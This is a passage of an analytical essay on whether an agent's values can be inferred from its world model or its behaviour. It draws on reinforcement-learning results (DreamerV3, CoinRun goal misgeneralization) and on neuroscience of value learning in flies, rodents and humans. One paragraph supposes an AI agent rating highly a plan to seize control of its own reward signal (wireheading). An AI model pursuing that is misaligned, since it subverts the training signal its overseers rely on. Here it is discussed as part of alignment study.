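The measurement is also limited to a reward head, which estimates the reward of a single step. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a critic on the same latents but didn't report its fraction, which could be higher or lower. They have also withdrawn a claim from earlier versions of the paper that the fraction could predict how well a planner would perform with a given world model. That claim rested on one training run with a correlation of −0.71, but across further runs the correlation went as high as +0.79. The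 withdrawal doesn't affect the theorem or the point that a decoder can miss what an evaluator responds to, although in this one small agent the decoder seems to have missed little under ordinary conditions. The argument from separate weights is the stronger reason to distrust images, and it would hold even if the decoder rendered everything.

### Predicted reward and the value in force

A world model can generate more than images. DreamerV3's world model includes a reward predictor, so an inspector could run it forward and see how much reward it predicts. But predicted reward can differ from the *value in force*, the evaluation that decides what the agent does.

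Byrnes says that he expects cocaine to produce intense feelings, but that the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral. An inspector who generated predictions from his world model would find those expected feelings and might wrongly conclude that he was tempted. This is one man's introspection, so it is weak evidence about brains. But an agent could coherently be built this way, and an inspector of such an agent would make the same mistake.

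Byrnes argues that designers shouldn't want more training to close the gap completely. If an agent's evaluators matched its reward signal in every case, they would give a high score to a plan to seize control of that signal, which is called wireheading. But the evaluators have to match the reward to some extent, or training would teach the agent nothing. If Byrnes is right, even a well-designed brain-like AGI would predict some rewards that it doesn't want to a matching degree.

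LunarLander has a different gap, between predicted and real reward. A crash carries a reward of −100. When the model observes a crash, its reward head outputs about −80. When it imagines the crash up to 25 steps ahead, the reward head outputs only −7 to −10. Smolyanskiy and Shock found this in every run they tested.

The planner in that experiment, however, relies largely on the imagined rewards. It has no critic. It imagines 384 sequences of actions at a time and scores each step as 0.2 times the predicted reward minus 2.5 times the predicted probability that the episode ends. Before discounting, an imagined crash therefore lowers the score by 1.4 to 2 points through the reward term, whereas an accurate prediction would lower it by 20. The reply is partly right here, because the reward head serves as an evaluator inside the world model, so generated reward reveals much of what guides the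 planner. But the decoder's eight numbers still don't show how the planner will score them, and the reward head doesn't show the factors 0.2 and 2.5, which the researchers chose by hand.

### What imagined behaviour shows

An inspector could also run the actor inside the world model and watch what it does. If the agent walks to the bakery in every imagined street, that is evidence that it likes cake, because the critic helped to train the actor. But the rollout only shows what the actor tends to do in situations that the world model can generate, with consequences that the world model predicts. An agent that avoids the bakery may dislike cake, but it may also have an old habit of taking another street, or a world model that wrongly predicts a locked door.

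The actor and critic of a single agent can even have different preferences. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. The agent had no world model, so the researchers watched it play the actual game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. On such levels, an agent that pursues the coin, one that pursues the wall, and one that just runs right all behave the same.

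Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they put the agent in levels where it could pass through the end wall. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an actor that sought the highest value would have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

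Inferring the critic's preferences from this behaviour would have given the wrong answer, and so would predicting the behaviour from the critic. The trained actor in this agent, as in DreamerV3, chooses its actions without using the critic, so any evaluation that affects those choices is already in the actor's weights. For agents of this kind, a rollout is probably a better guide than the critic to what the agent will do next, even though it is a poor guide to what the critic computes.

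Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit on inferring preferences from behaviour. They model an agent's policy π, its rule for what to do in every situation, as the output of a planner *p* applied to a reward function *R*, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*, such as one that ignores *R* and always outputs π.

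A less trivial case comes from negating both parts. Define the negated planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

An agent that competently pursues cake therefore behaves exactly like one that hates cake and reliably fails to avoid it. Their policies are identical everywhere, so observing them in more situations won't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, in any reasonable programming language, the negated pair takes about as much code to describe as the original, and some absurd pairs take less. To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how it is likely to go wrong, which can't be learned from behaviour alone.

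The result is less worrying when engineers can inspect the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing about the mechanism behind it. An engineer who knows that training made the actor favour what the critic rated highly has good reason to reject the perversely incompetent planner. However, she knows this from the training code, not from watching rollouts, and she still has to look at the critic to find out what it rated highly.

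### Guessing from the content

Most people who saw that an agent was imagining a cake would guess that it wanted one. When the agent is another person, this is often a good guess. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on when somebody else is acting irrationally, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they plan. So the guess is accurate because the guesser's values are similar to the other person's. Most people would probably guess that Plan2Explore's cheetah wants to run forward, and they would be wrong whenever the engineers had attached the backward critic.

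Somebody who knew how the engineers had defined the reward could do better than this, but that knowledge wouldn't come from the image. Even that knowledge might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to it. Someone who saw the training maze and knew the agent was after the yellow line could easily have described its goal as finding the line. The image showed both the colour and the shape but gave no sign that the colour was what mattered.

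## Experiments in which value changes and the representation stays

Plan2Explore could attach a forward critic or a backward critic to the same world model because its code kept the parts separate. Neuroscientists can't swap an animal's evaluator, so they change what a smell, a sound or a place leads to and look for the connections that change with it. Ideal evidence that value is separate from the representation would show that the neurons representing the stimulus respond as before, while their connections to the neurons that drive approach or avoidance change. Experiments in fruit flies come closest to showing both.

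### Smells in the fruit fly

The mushroom body is the main centre for associative memory in the insect brain. Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) describe it in the fruit fly *Drosophila* in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*. Smell signals reach about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each odour activates only a few of these cells, and the set of active cells represents the odour. The Kenyon cells' parallel axons run through 15 compartments, where they connect to just 34 output neurons in each half of the brain. Dopamine neurons project to the same compartments, and reward and punishment activate different sets of these neurons.

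The wiring into the Kenyon cells differs from fly to fly, so genes can't specify that a particular Kenyon cell means danger. This is the same interface problem that Byrnes raised about the bakery. But the output neurons come in 21 recognisable types, and genes can connect each type to approach or avoidance. Learning then only has to adjust the synapses between the Kenyon cells and the output neurons.

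Aso and colleagues bred flies in which red light activates chosen types of output neuron. They put groups of about 20 flies in a dark arena 10 cm across and lit two of its four quadrants. Their preference index is the number of flies in the lit quadrants minus the number in the dark ones, divided by the total. Activating some types of output neuron drew the flies into the light, while activating others drove them out of it. Every type that repelled the flies releases the transmitter glutamate, and every type that attracted them releases GABA or acetylcholine. The flies had no training and the arena had no odour, so output neurons can evidently produce attraction or aversion that isn't tied to any particular stimulus.

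This doesn't show where the learned value is stored, because activating a neuron near the end of a pathway will move the fly wherever the learning happened. The evidence for where it is stored is less direct. Flies need dopamine receptors and a gene called *rutabaga* specifically in their Kenyon cells to form odour memories, and activating dopamine neurons while a fly smells an odour can replace a real reward or punishment. Aso and colleagues also cite then-unpublished recordings by Hige and colleagues, in which the output neurons' responses to odours varied between individual flies in a way that depended on *rutabaga*. These findings fit a model in which dopamine changes the strength of the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons.

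*Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* (2016) reports a test for the change in trained flies. One group smelled an odour for a minute while receiving 12 electric shocks, then a different odour for a minute without shocks. A control group smelled both odours but got no shocks. Within about an hour, the researchers were measuring the responses of MVP2, an output neuron that releases GABA, under a microscope. The punished odour now excited MVP2 less. *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior* (Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues, 2015) covers a group of output neurons that release glutamate. Reward training and punishment training had opposite effects on how strongly the odour drove some of these neurons. Blocking the group in untrained flies turned avoidance of an odour into approach.

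A small example shows how such changes could alter value without altering the odour code. Suppose that odour A activates Kenyon cells 1, 2 and 3, and odour B activates cells 3, 4 and 5. Each Kenyon cell has one synapse onto an approach neuron and one onto an avoidance neuron, all with a strength of 1. Take the valence of an odour to be the approach neuron's input minus the avoidance neuron's:

*V* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

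Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if Kenyon cell *i* is active and 0 if it isn't, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the strengths of its two synapses. Both odours start with a valence of 3 − 3 = 0. The fly then gets shocks while it smells A, and dopamine halves the strength of the synapses from the active cells to the approach neuron. The valence of A falls to 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. The valence of B also falls, to 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, because both odours activate cell 3. Each odour still activates the same cells. As in the critic's learning rule, only the weights from active inputs change. Two odours share fewer cells when the code is sparser, so an aversion to one spreads less to the other.

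The synapses seem to change mainly on the sending side, in the Kenyon cells' terminals, so the value is physically stored in the neurons that represent the odour. This makes it harder to separate content neatly from value, but I don't think it matters much.

 

A terminal's strength affects only what the output neuron receives, not which Kenyon cells fire for an odour. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* (2023) reports that calcium signals can change differently in terminals on the same axon. This suggests that the changes are local and don't alter the whole cell.

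Signals also pass in both directions between content and evaluation. The mushroom body and the dopamine neurons synapse onto each other, and *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons* (2017) describes the resulting feedback loop as necessary for learning. Besides their role in teaching, dopamine neurons can affect behaviour immediately. *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions* (Mohammad, Mai and colleagues, 2024) reports that activating them attracts or repels flies at once, even without the sensory neurons that odour memory requires. An experimenter who activates dopamine neurons therefore has to check whether the fly learned something or was only reacting.

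A connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them, can show which routes exist and where value could be stored, but working out what a fly has learned also takes experiments. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) analyses such a map for the mushroom body. *Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement* (2023) uses connectomics and light activation to find neurons, one step beyond the output neurons, that make a fly turn upwind. Output neurons from reward-memory compartments inhibit these upwind neurons, and those from punishment-memory compartments excite them. After reward training, an inhibiting output neuron responds less to the odour, so the upwind neurons respond more and the fly heads into the wind.

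The mushroom body isn't the only part of the fly's brain that assigns value to odours. *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain* (2021) links innate responses to odours with a separate area, the lateral horn. An odour code is also much simpler than a world model, and none of these experiments shows Kenyon cells predicting what will happen next. The fly experiments are good evidence that a brain can represent identity and learned value separately, but weaker evidence that a mammal's cortex and striatum do.

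### Sounds in rats and mice

The closest mammalian counterpart to the fly experiments is a study of the synapses from the auditory cortex to the auditory striatum, at the rear of the striatum. In *Selective corticostriatal plasticity during acquisition of an auditory discrimination task*, Xiong, Znamenskiy and Zador (2015) trained rats to go to one port when they heard a burst of low overlapping tones and to another when the tones were high.

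The researchers used a virus to make neurons in the left auditory cortex sensitive to light, and put optical fibres and electrodes in the left auditory striatum. A flash excited the cortical axons directly, and the electrodes recorded the striatum's response. After correcting for how many axons the flash had excited, the researchers could treat a stronger response as a sign of stronger synapses, regardless of activity in the cortex. This method therefore measures synaptic weights, whereas most recordings measure activity, which shows only that a region carries a signal.

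In the main group of rats, low tones meant "go right". Each half of the brain mainly controls movement to the opposite side, so training should have strengthened the synapses for low tones in the left striatum.

| Training | Recording sites | Mean change in synaptic strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tone task | 17 tuned to low tones | +30% |
| Tone task | 6 tuned to high tones | −3% (not significant) |
| Visual task with the same movements | 12 in the auditory striatum | −17% (not significant) |
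| Tone task, after the visual task | 6 of those 12 | +36% |

The visual task makes it unlikely that the movements alone strengthened the synapses. Xiong and colleagues also examined brain slices from 14 more rats, half of which had learned the opposite rule. Axons for low and high tones end in different bands of the striatum, so the researchers could measure how synaptic strength changed from one band to the other. In all 14 rats, the direction of this gradient matched the rule the rat had learned. Guessing would get all 14 right about once in 16,000 attempts, although the gradient was statistically significant by itself in only 6 of the slices.

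The rats had to learn which way to go in response to each sound. They hadn't learned that one sound was better than the other, because a correct response to either earned a reward. In reinforcement-learning terms, the strengthened synapses look more like part of an actor than part of a critic. The experiment supports a separation between hearing a sound and knowing what to do about it, which is related to the separation between knowledge and value but isn't the same.

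Ghosh and Zador (2021), in *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, found a more serious complication. They trained mice on a similar task until the mice got more than 80% of trials right in several consecutive sessions, and then reversed the rule. The mice learned the new rule about as quickly as the old one, in an average of 12.5 sessions compared with 12.9. If the synapses stored the current rule, the gradient should have reversed too, but in 12 of 14 mice it still matched the first rule more than two weeks after they had learned it. Using the gradient to predict the current behavior of those 12 mice would have given the wrong answer.

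So these synapses fail the test, because their weights don't change when the reward changes but the facts about the stimulus don't. At best, they store part of what determines the mouse's choice. Suppose they favour going right by 1, and another circuit learns to favour going left by 2 under the new rule. The mouse then goes left although the old synapses haven't changed, and it can later return to the old rule without relearning everything. Ghosh and Zador don't know where such a correction would be. It might involve changes that differ between types of striatal neuron, which their measurement could miss, or other areas linked to reversal learning, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the ventral striatum. They also allow that the step from sound to action may happen outside the auditory striatum.

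This part of the striatum may also be unrepresentative of the rest. Ghosh and Zador note that the dopamine it receives may not signal the usual reward prediction error. Many of its neurons respond to the details of a sound, and Guo, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Stable representation of sounds in the posterior striatum during flexible auditory decisions*, found that fewer than 13% of the sound-responsive neurons encoded the link between sound and action. *Formation of an auditory sensory representation in posterior striatum* (2025) reports that in gerbils, a representation of sound emerges there during a brief period of associative learning, so a region on the evaluator's side of the proposed division can also acquire content.

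Different parts of the striatum may also matter at different times. Setogawa, Okauchi and colleagues found that as rats learned to tell sounds apart, activity peaked in one part of the lateral striatum midway through and in another part later (*Acquisition of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits*, 2025). A measurement at one site and one time could easily miss this.

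### A place memory that changes from bad to good

Experiments in mice provide better evidence about a memory that changes from bad to good. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, used male mice whose active neurons make a light-sensitive protein unless their food contains an antibiotic. Removing the antibiotic before an experience and restoring it afterwards labels the cells that were active during it, so light can reactivate them later. The researchers labelled cells in either the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that encodes contexts, or the basolateral amygdala.

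On day 3 of the main experiment, the mice received four foot shocks in a box, and the cells active at the time acquired the label. On day 5, the mice explored a different box in which entering one end switched on the light in their brains. Mice with labels in either the dentate gyrus or the amygdala avoided that end. On day 7, the researchers reactivated the labelled cells while each mouse spent 12 minutes with two females, and on day 9 they tested whether the mice would now seek out the light. The 16 mice with labels in the dentate gyrus sought it out more than control mice did, but the 19 with labels in the amygdala did not. Light on day 7 without females present didn't produce the switch. The reverse experiment, from female company to shocks, gave the same pattern, although the dentate gyrus result only just reached statistical significance.

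The switch also affected the original memory. Mice with labeled dentate cells froze less when returned to the box where they had received the shocks, even though they hadn't been there since.

To find out what had changed, Redondo and colleagues labelled cells in the dentate gyrus and amygdala of another set of mice and later reactivated only those in the dentate gyrus. The labelled dentate cells responded about as often in mice that had undergone the switch as in controls. In the amygdala, fewer of the labelled cells responded, but about as many cells were active in total. The memory of the place had apparently lost some of its connection to one set of amygdala cells and gained a connection to another.

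Redondo and colleagues conclude that individual amygdala cells are hardwired for either fear or reward. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) cites later work that found genetically distinct populations for negative and positive valence in different parts of the basolateral amygdala. This resembles the fly's arrangement, since learning changes which cells a given content excites but not what those cells stand for.

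However, the dentate gyrus influences the amygdala only indirectly, so the synapses that changed could be anywhere along the route. Some might be elsewhere in the hippocampus, which would put part of the value inside what most accounts would call the world model. The experiment shows that the cells representing a place can keep their role while the place's valence changes, but not exactly where the valence is stored.

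The hippocampal cells may not be neutral in valence either. Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022) concluded that hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams (the physical traces of memories). In *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* (2022), reactivating the trace of a positive or neutral experience reduced a mouse's fear more than reactivating the trace of a negative one. These results could mean that the hippocampus stores some value, that its cells carry value because of their connections to other areas, or that good and bad experiences differ in content. The 2026 review treats the question as open. Even if the cells start out with a valence, Redondo and colleagues' result suggests that it can change.

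### Tastes and music without their value

Another approach is to remove the value and check whether the content remains. Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018) did this with sweet and bitter tastes in mice, in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*. The two tastes activate separate areas of the taste cortex, which send axons to separate parts of the amygdala. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes how activating the sweet pathway makes mice lick plain water more, and activating the bitter pathway makes them lick it less. Manipulating these pathways can also reverse a mouse's reaction to a real sweet or bitter taste. When the researchers silenced the amygdala, the mice no longer behaved as if sweet was good and bitter was bad, but they could still tell the two apart.

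This is probably the most direct evidence in mammals that content can survive without its usual value. But mice don't have to learn to like sugar, so the experiment concerns innate value more than learned value. The separation may also begin before the cortex. *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons* (2022) cites evidence that different neurons in the brainstem already respond to appetitive and aversive tastes. Silencing the amygdala also can't have removed all evaluation, because a mouse can show that it recognises a taste only by doing something it has a reason to do.

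Studies of smell give similar results. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) reports that, in people rating odours, individual neurons in the amygdala responded more to odours the person liked, with no significant difference in the other regions recorded. The recordings show where value is carried but do not establish where it is stored. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) traces the innate value of odours to separate circuits in a part of the amygdala that receives smell signals.

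People with specific musical anhedonia get little pleasure from music but still enjoy other things, such as food and sex. If they hear music normally, they are a natural example of content without value. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* (2025) reports that they feel as strong an urge to move to music as other people do. Wanting to move to a beat requires hearing it, so at least their sense of rhythm seems to work, though this isn't a full test of musical perception. The urge also means that music still motivates them somewhat, which would make sense if separate evaluators handle pleasure and movement.

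A weak connection between the auditory cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, might cause musical anhedonia. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* (2018) describes a study in which activity in the nucleus accumbens tracked people's offers as they decided how much to pay for unfamiliar songs. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* (2017) examines one man, BW, with a severe case.

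His brain had less white matter between the auditory cortex and the nucleus accumbens on the left side, but the fibres there scored higher on a measure of how uniformly they are aligned. This mixed result from one person is hard to interpret, and a lifetime of not enjoying music could itself have affected the connection. Researchers still don't agree on which brain areas are responsible.

### Learning also changes the sensory cortex

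The representation often changes too when an animal learns what things are worth, and nothing above shows otherwise. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that learning can change a neuron's receptive field, the range of stimuli to which it responds. Typically, a neuron in the auditory cortex shifts its preferred frequency towards that of a tone that regularly comes before a shock or a reward. Dopamine, a signal that trains the evaluator, can also reshape the representation. Stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons whenever a tone plays can enlarge the area of auditory cortex that responds to the tone.

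Xiong and colleagues' method couldn't have detected a change in how the cortex responds to sound. The flash of light bypasses those responses, and the researchers determined each site's preferred tones before training began. Their results show that the synapses in the striatum changed, but leave open whether the cortex changed too. *Selective Increase of Auditory Cortico-Striatal Coherence during Auditory-Cued Go/NoGo Discrimination Learning* (2016) reports that as gerbils learned to move when they heard one tone and stay put when they heard another, activity in the auditory cortex and the striatum became more closely coordinated, but only during the "move" tone. Changes in either region could have produced this.

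The two kinds of learning also affect each other. The review *The Enemy within* (2013) points out that if learning makes one group of cortical neurons respond more and others less, the striatum receives different inputs, which may change its synapses.

Suppose a tone produces a cortical response of 1 and a linear critic gives that response a weight of 0.4, so the tone's value is 0.4. If learning doubles the response, the value rises to 0.8 although the critic hasn't changed. By the definition of storage used so far, the cortex now stores part of the value. But a stronger response can't turn a good tone into a bad one, because the sign comes from the critic's weight. With many inputs, a large enough shift from neurons with positive weights to neurons with negative ones could reverse the sign. The known changes in auditory cortex don't look much like this, since both shocks and rewards can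 shift neurons towards the tone that predicts them. These changes seem to reflect how much a tone matters more than whether it is good or bad.

The strict claim that none of the learned value lies in the world model is therefore probably false for mammals. A weaker claim seems much more likely, that good and bad things differ mainly in the connections from their representations to the evaluator. The fly results and the switch in the dentate gyrus support this claim fairly well, and the taste results support it for innate value. Ghosh and Zador's result weakens the evidence that these connections are specifically in the striatum, where Byrnes places them. A better test would follow the same cortical neurons and their striatal synapses through training and reversal, and block plasticity in each place in turn to see which changes the animal needs.

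## Striatum and dopamine as the brain's critic

Ghosh and Zador's mice learned a new rule while the synapses in their auditory striatum still matched the old one, so the case for the striatum as the brain's evaluator needs other evidence. Most of that evidence concerns a theory older than Byrnes's, in which the basal ganglia (the striatum, the pallidum and a few neighbouring nuclei) contain an actor and a critic, and dopamine trains both.

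### The learning rule in anatomical terms

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles a temporal-difference error. For example, a cue might come shortly before a reward of 1, with no discounting. Before training, nothing predicts the reward, so the error when it arrives is 1. After training, the cue has a value of 1, so the error is 1 at the cue, which nothing predicted, and 1 − 1 = 0 at the reward. If the reward fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons show all of these patterns. They respond to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict reward, and they fire less when an expected reward is missing.

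In the critic's rule Δ*w*ᵢ = αδ*x*ᵢ, the input *x*ᵢ corresponds to the firing of a cortical neuron, the weight *w*ᵢ to the strength of its synapse onto a striatal neuron, and δ to the rise or fall in dopamine.

Researchers disagree about which striatal neurons are the critic. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) summarises the usual view, in which the ventral striatum predicts value and the dorsal striatum selects actions. O'Doherty and colleagues found some support for this division in human brain scans in 2004. Activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors whether or not people had to choose, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed them only when people's own choices earned the reward. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv used the same division in 2008 to interpret the effects of cocaine on rats.

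Another version divides the striatum into small patches, called striosomes, and the matrix around them. A critic would need to send signals to dopamine neurons, and striosomes are thought to supply most of the striatum's input to those in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region. *Multiplexed action-outcome representation by striatal striosome-matrix compartments* (2022) reports that in mice, striosome neurons responded more strongly than matrix neurons to rewards and unpleasant air puffs, particularly when prediction errors were large.

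The striatum's projection neurons also come in two types, which occur throughout it. D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them, and the names refer to their dopamine receptors. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) describes a model in which the tendency to take an action, *G*, is the strength of the cortical synapses onto D1 neurons for that action. The tendency to hold back, *N*, is the strength of the synapses onto the matching D2 neurons. After the action earns a reward *r*, they change as follows:

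*G* → *G* + α*G*(*r* − *V*)

*N* → *N* − α*N*(*r* − *V*)

If *G* and *N* both start at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the reward is 0.5 higher than predicted, *G* rises to 1.05 and *N* falls to 0.95.

### How dopamine neurons could compute the error

To compute a temporal-difference error, dopamine neurons must receive the critic's value and compare it with the value a moment earlier. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this computation in mice. Natural rewards affect much of the brain, so the researchers replaced them with light that excited dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The light followed one odour on 75% of trials and never followed another.

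During training, dopamine release began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the light didn't come. These responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. D1 neurons in the accumbens also began to respond more strongly to the odour, but D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons didn't respond directly to the dopamine, so their activity resembled a prediction more than a reward signal.

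The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that hadn't had the odour training. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation began and fell below its usual level when the stimulation stopped. When stimulation ramped up gradually, the rise was small and the drop at the end was large. All of this roughly matches the temporal-difference error for a value that changes continuously, which, leaving out reward, is

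δ = d*V*/d*t* + (ln γ)*V*.

The first term responds to changes in value. The second is negative when γ is below 1, so it lowers dopamine while value stays high. Campbell and colleagues used the size of this effect to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, which means a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. An earlier study of mice estimated γ at 0.56, but another estimated it at about 0.9.

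The comparison seems to be built in, while experience determines which odours excite the D1 neurons. This is close to what the critic theory requires. Also as expected, switching off the accumbens with a drug in mice trained with real water made dopamine neurons respond more to predicted water and less to the cue, without increasing their response to unpredicted water.

Outside researchers described some of the study's gaps in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026). Kauê Costa noted that the mice's facial movements changed but that nobody had shown that the stimulation changed their choices. Vijay Namboodiri said the results don't fully rule out his own theory, in which dopamine signals whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. The recordings also measured the firing of D1 neurons rather than the strength of their synapses, so some of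 the learning could have happened upstream.

### Value signals and slow drifts

Recordings of animals making choices provide older evidence for value in the striatum. In 2005, Samejima and colleagues recorded from monkeys that turned a handle left or right for rewards of varying probability. Before the monkeys chose, the activity of more than a third of the striatal projection neurons depended on the value of turning the handle in one particular direction. An action's value here is the reward the animal can expect from taking it, whether or not it does.

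Such correlations can be spurious. Suppose a rat completes four blocks of 40 trials, and the better side switches at each new block. The value of going left rises and falls slowly over the session. The firing rates of many neurons also change slowly, for reasons such as tiredness. A neuron whose firing happens to increase as left becomes more valuable will seem to encode that value. An ordinary statistical test treats the 160 trials as independent observations, although value and firing rise and fall only a few times during the session.

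Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised this objection in 2018. They compared neurons with behaviour from sessions in which those neurons hadn't been recorded, so any match had to be a coincidence. Against this baseline, an existing data set from the ventral striatum and ventral pallidum contained no more value neurons than expected by chance. They also argued that supposed value neurons might encode only how likely the animal is to choose an action, which rises and falls with the action's value.

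Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing recordings from 27 rats. They first tested simulated neurons whose activity drifted but encoded nothing. The ordinary test labelled more than 10% of these as action-value neurons, instead of the expected 5% or so. Four stricter tests, including the one that uses other sessions, labelled about 5%. In the real neurons, the stricter tests still found action-value signals in the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Three of the four also found them in the other frontal areas studied. No test found them in the dorsolateral part of the striatum, although neurons there carried the value of the chosen action around the time the rat learned the outcome.

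Shin and colleagues think the test with other sessions is probably too strict. The better side switched in every session, so values from different days resembled each other, and a real value neuron could match both. To address the other objection, they compared the sum of the two action values with the difference between them. A neuron that encodes only the tendency to go left should follow the difference but not the sum. Depending on the area, between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons followed the sum, so choice tendencies can't account for all the signals. The researchers found a similar mixture in monkeys whose rewards varied randomly from trial to trial, which removes the problem of slow drift.

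The reply makes a good case that value signals are real, but it weakens the argument that they distinguish the striatum from other regions. Error signals are widespread too. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (Makino and Suhaimi, 2025) found them across the upper surface of the cortex. Like other recordings, these show which regions carry the signals but not where value is stored.

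### Values that come from stimulating dopamine neurons

An experimenter who uses dopamine stimulation as the reward has a better idea of where a value signal came from. In the preprint *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) rewarded mice by stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that sends dopamine mainly to the nucleus accumbens. The mice turned a wheel left or right. The better direction produced a tone 70% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the directions switched without warning. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive one second of stimulation.

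Researchers compared each of 5,109 striatal neurons from eight mice with baselines that preserved slow drifts, and found that 20.2% carried action values. The share was 27.3% in the middle part of the dorsal striatum and 13.6% in the accumbens. The accumbens also had the smallest share of neurons that carried the overall expected reward, which a critic there should represent under the usual theory.

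Pan-Vazquez and colleagues propose that dopamine trains action values indirectly. In their account, dopamine first makes the tone valuable, possibly in the accumbens, where 55.9% of neurons responded to it. The tone then trains action values in the dorsal striatum. In support of this, the mice chose similarly after hearing the tone whether or not they had collected the stimulation. In another version of the task, performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the tone, even though the stimulation came immediately after the choice.

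This challenges the simple view that the ventral striatum handles value and the dorsal striatum handles action, though it doesn't refute the idea of a critic in the striatum. The mice had also learned to switch directions for sugar water before the stimulation replaced it, so some of their skill at the task, including any knowledge of how the rewards switched, predates the stimulation.

### More than an average

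A critic that outputs a single expected reward can't distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the striatum can tell them apart. Some odours meant that a mouse would get 4 microlitres of water, others that it would get either 2 or 6 with equal probability, and others that it would get nothing. The researchers used two odours for each of these three conditions to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of a particular smell.

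The mice licked equally in anticipation of fixed and variable rewards, but their striatal neurons responded differently. Across nearly 14,000 neurons from 12 mice, the two odours that predicted variable rewards produced activity that was more similar to each other than to the activity for the fixed-reward odours. The largest pattern in the activity separated water from no water and accounted for about 73% of the variation between odours. Another pattern, which accounted for about 10%, separated fixed from variable rewards.

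Learning could produce this difference if some neurons learn more from good surprises and others from bad ones. Suppose that an optimistic predictor learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones. For the variable odour it settles where the two pulls balance:

3(6 − *V*) = *V* − 2, so *V* = 5.

A pessimistic predictor with the opposite ratio settles at 3. Both predict 4 for the fixed odour, and their average is 4 in either case. The gap between them represents the spread of the rewards. In Lowet and colleagues' model, D1 neurons are the more optimistic predictors and D2 neurons are the more pessimistic ones, which fire less as the value they predict rises. Separate recordings of the two types fitted the model.

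In five mice, the researchers also destroyed many of the dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum on one side of the brain before training. Neurons on the damaged side distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well, but they still separated water from no water. This may be because some dopamine neurons survived, or because average value doesn't need dopamine. Value could also have reached the damaged side from the intact one through the cortex, so the striatum on the damaged side would carry value it hadn't learned. The damage also made it harder to tell from neural activity which odour a mouse had smelled, so dopamine seems to affect how the striatum represents content as well as value.

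### Changing a choice without changing the evaluator

The rule Δ*w*ᵢ = αδ*x*ᵢ suggests that an animal changes its choices after a reward because dopamine has changed its synapses. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found a case in which this is probably wrong. They compare the animal to a person who stays at home on Saturday because she recognises what day it is, not because she has relearned the value of going to work.

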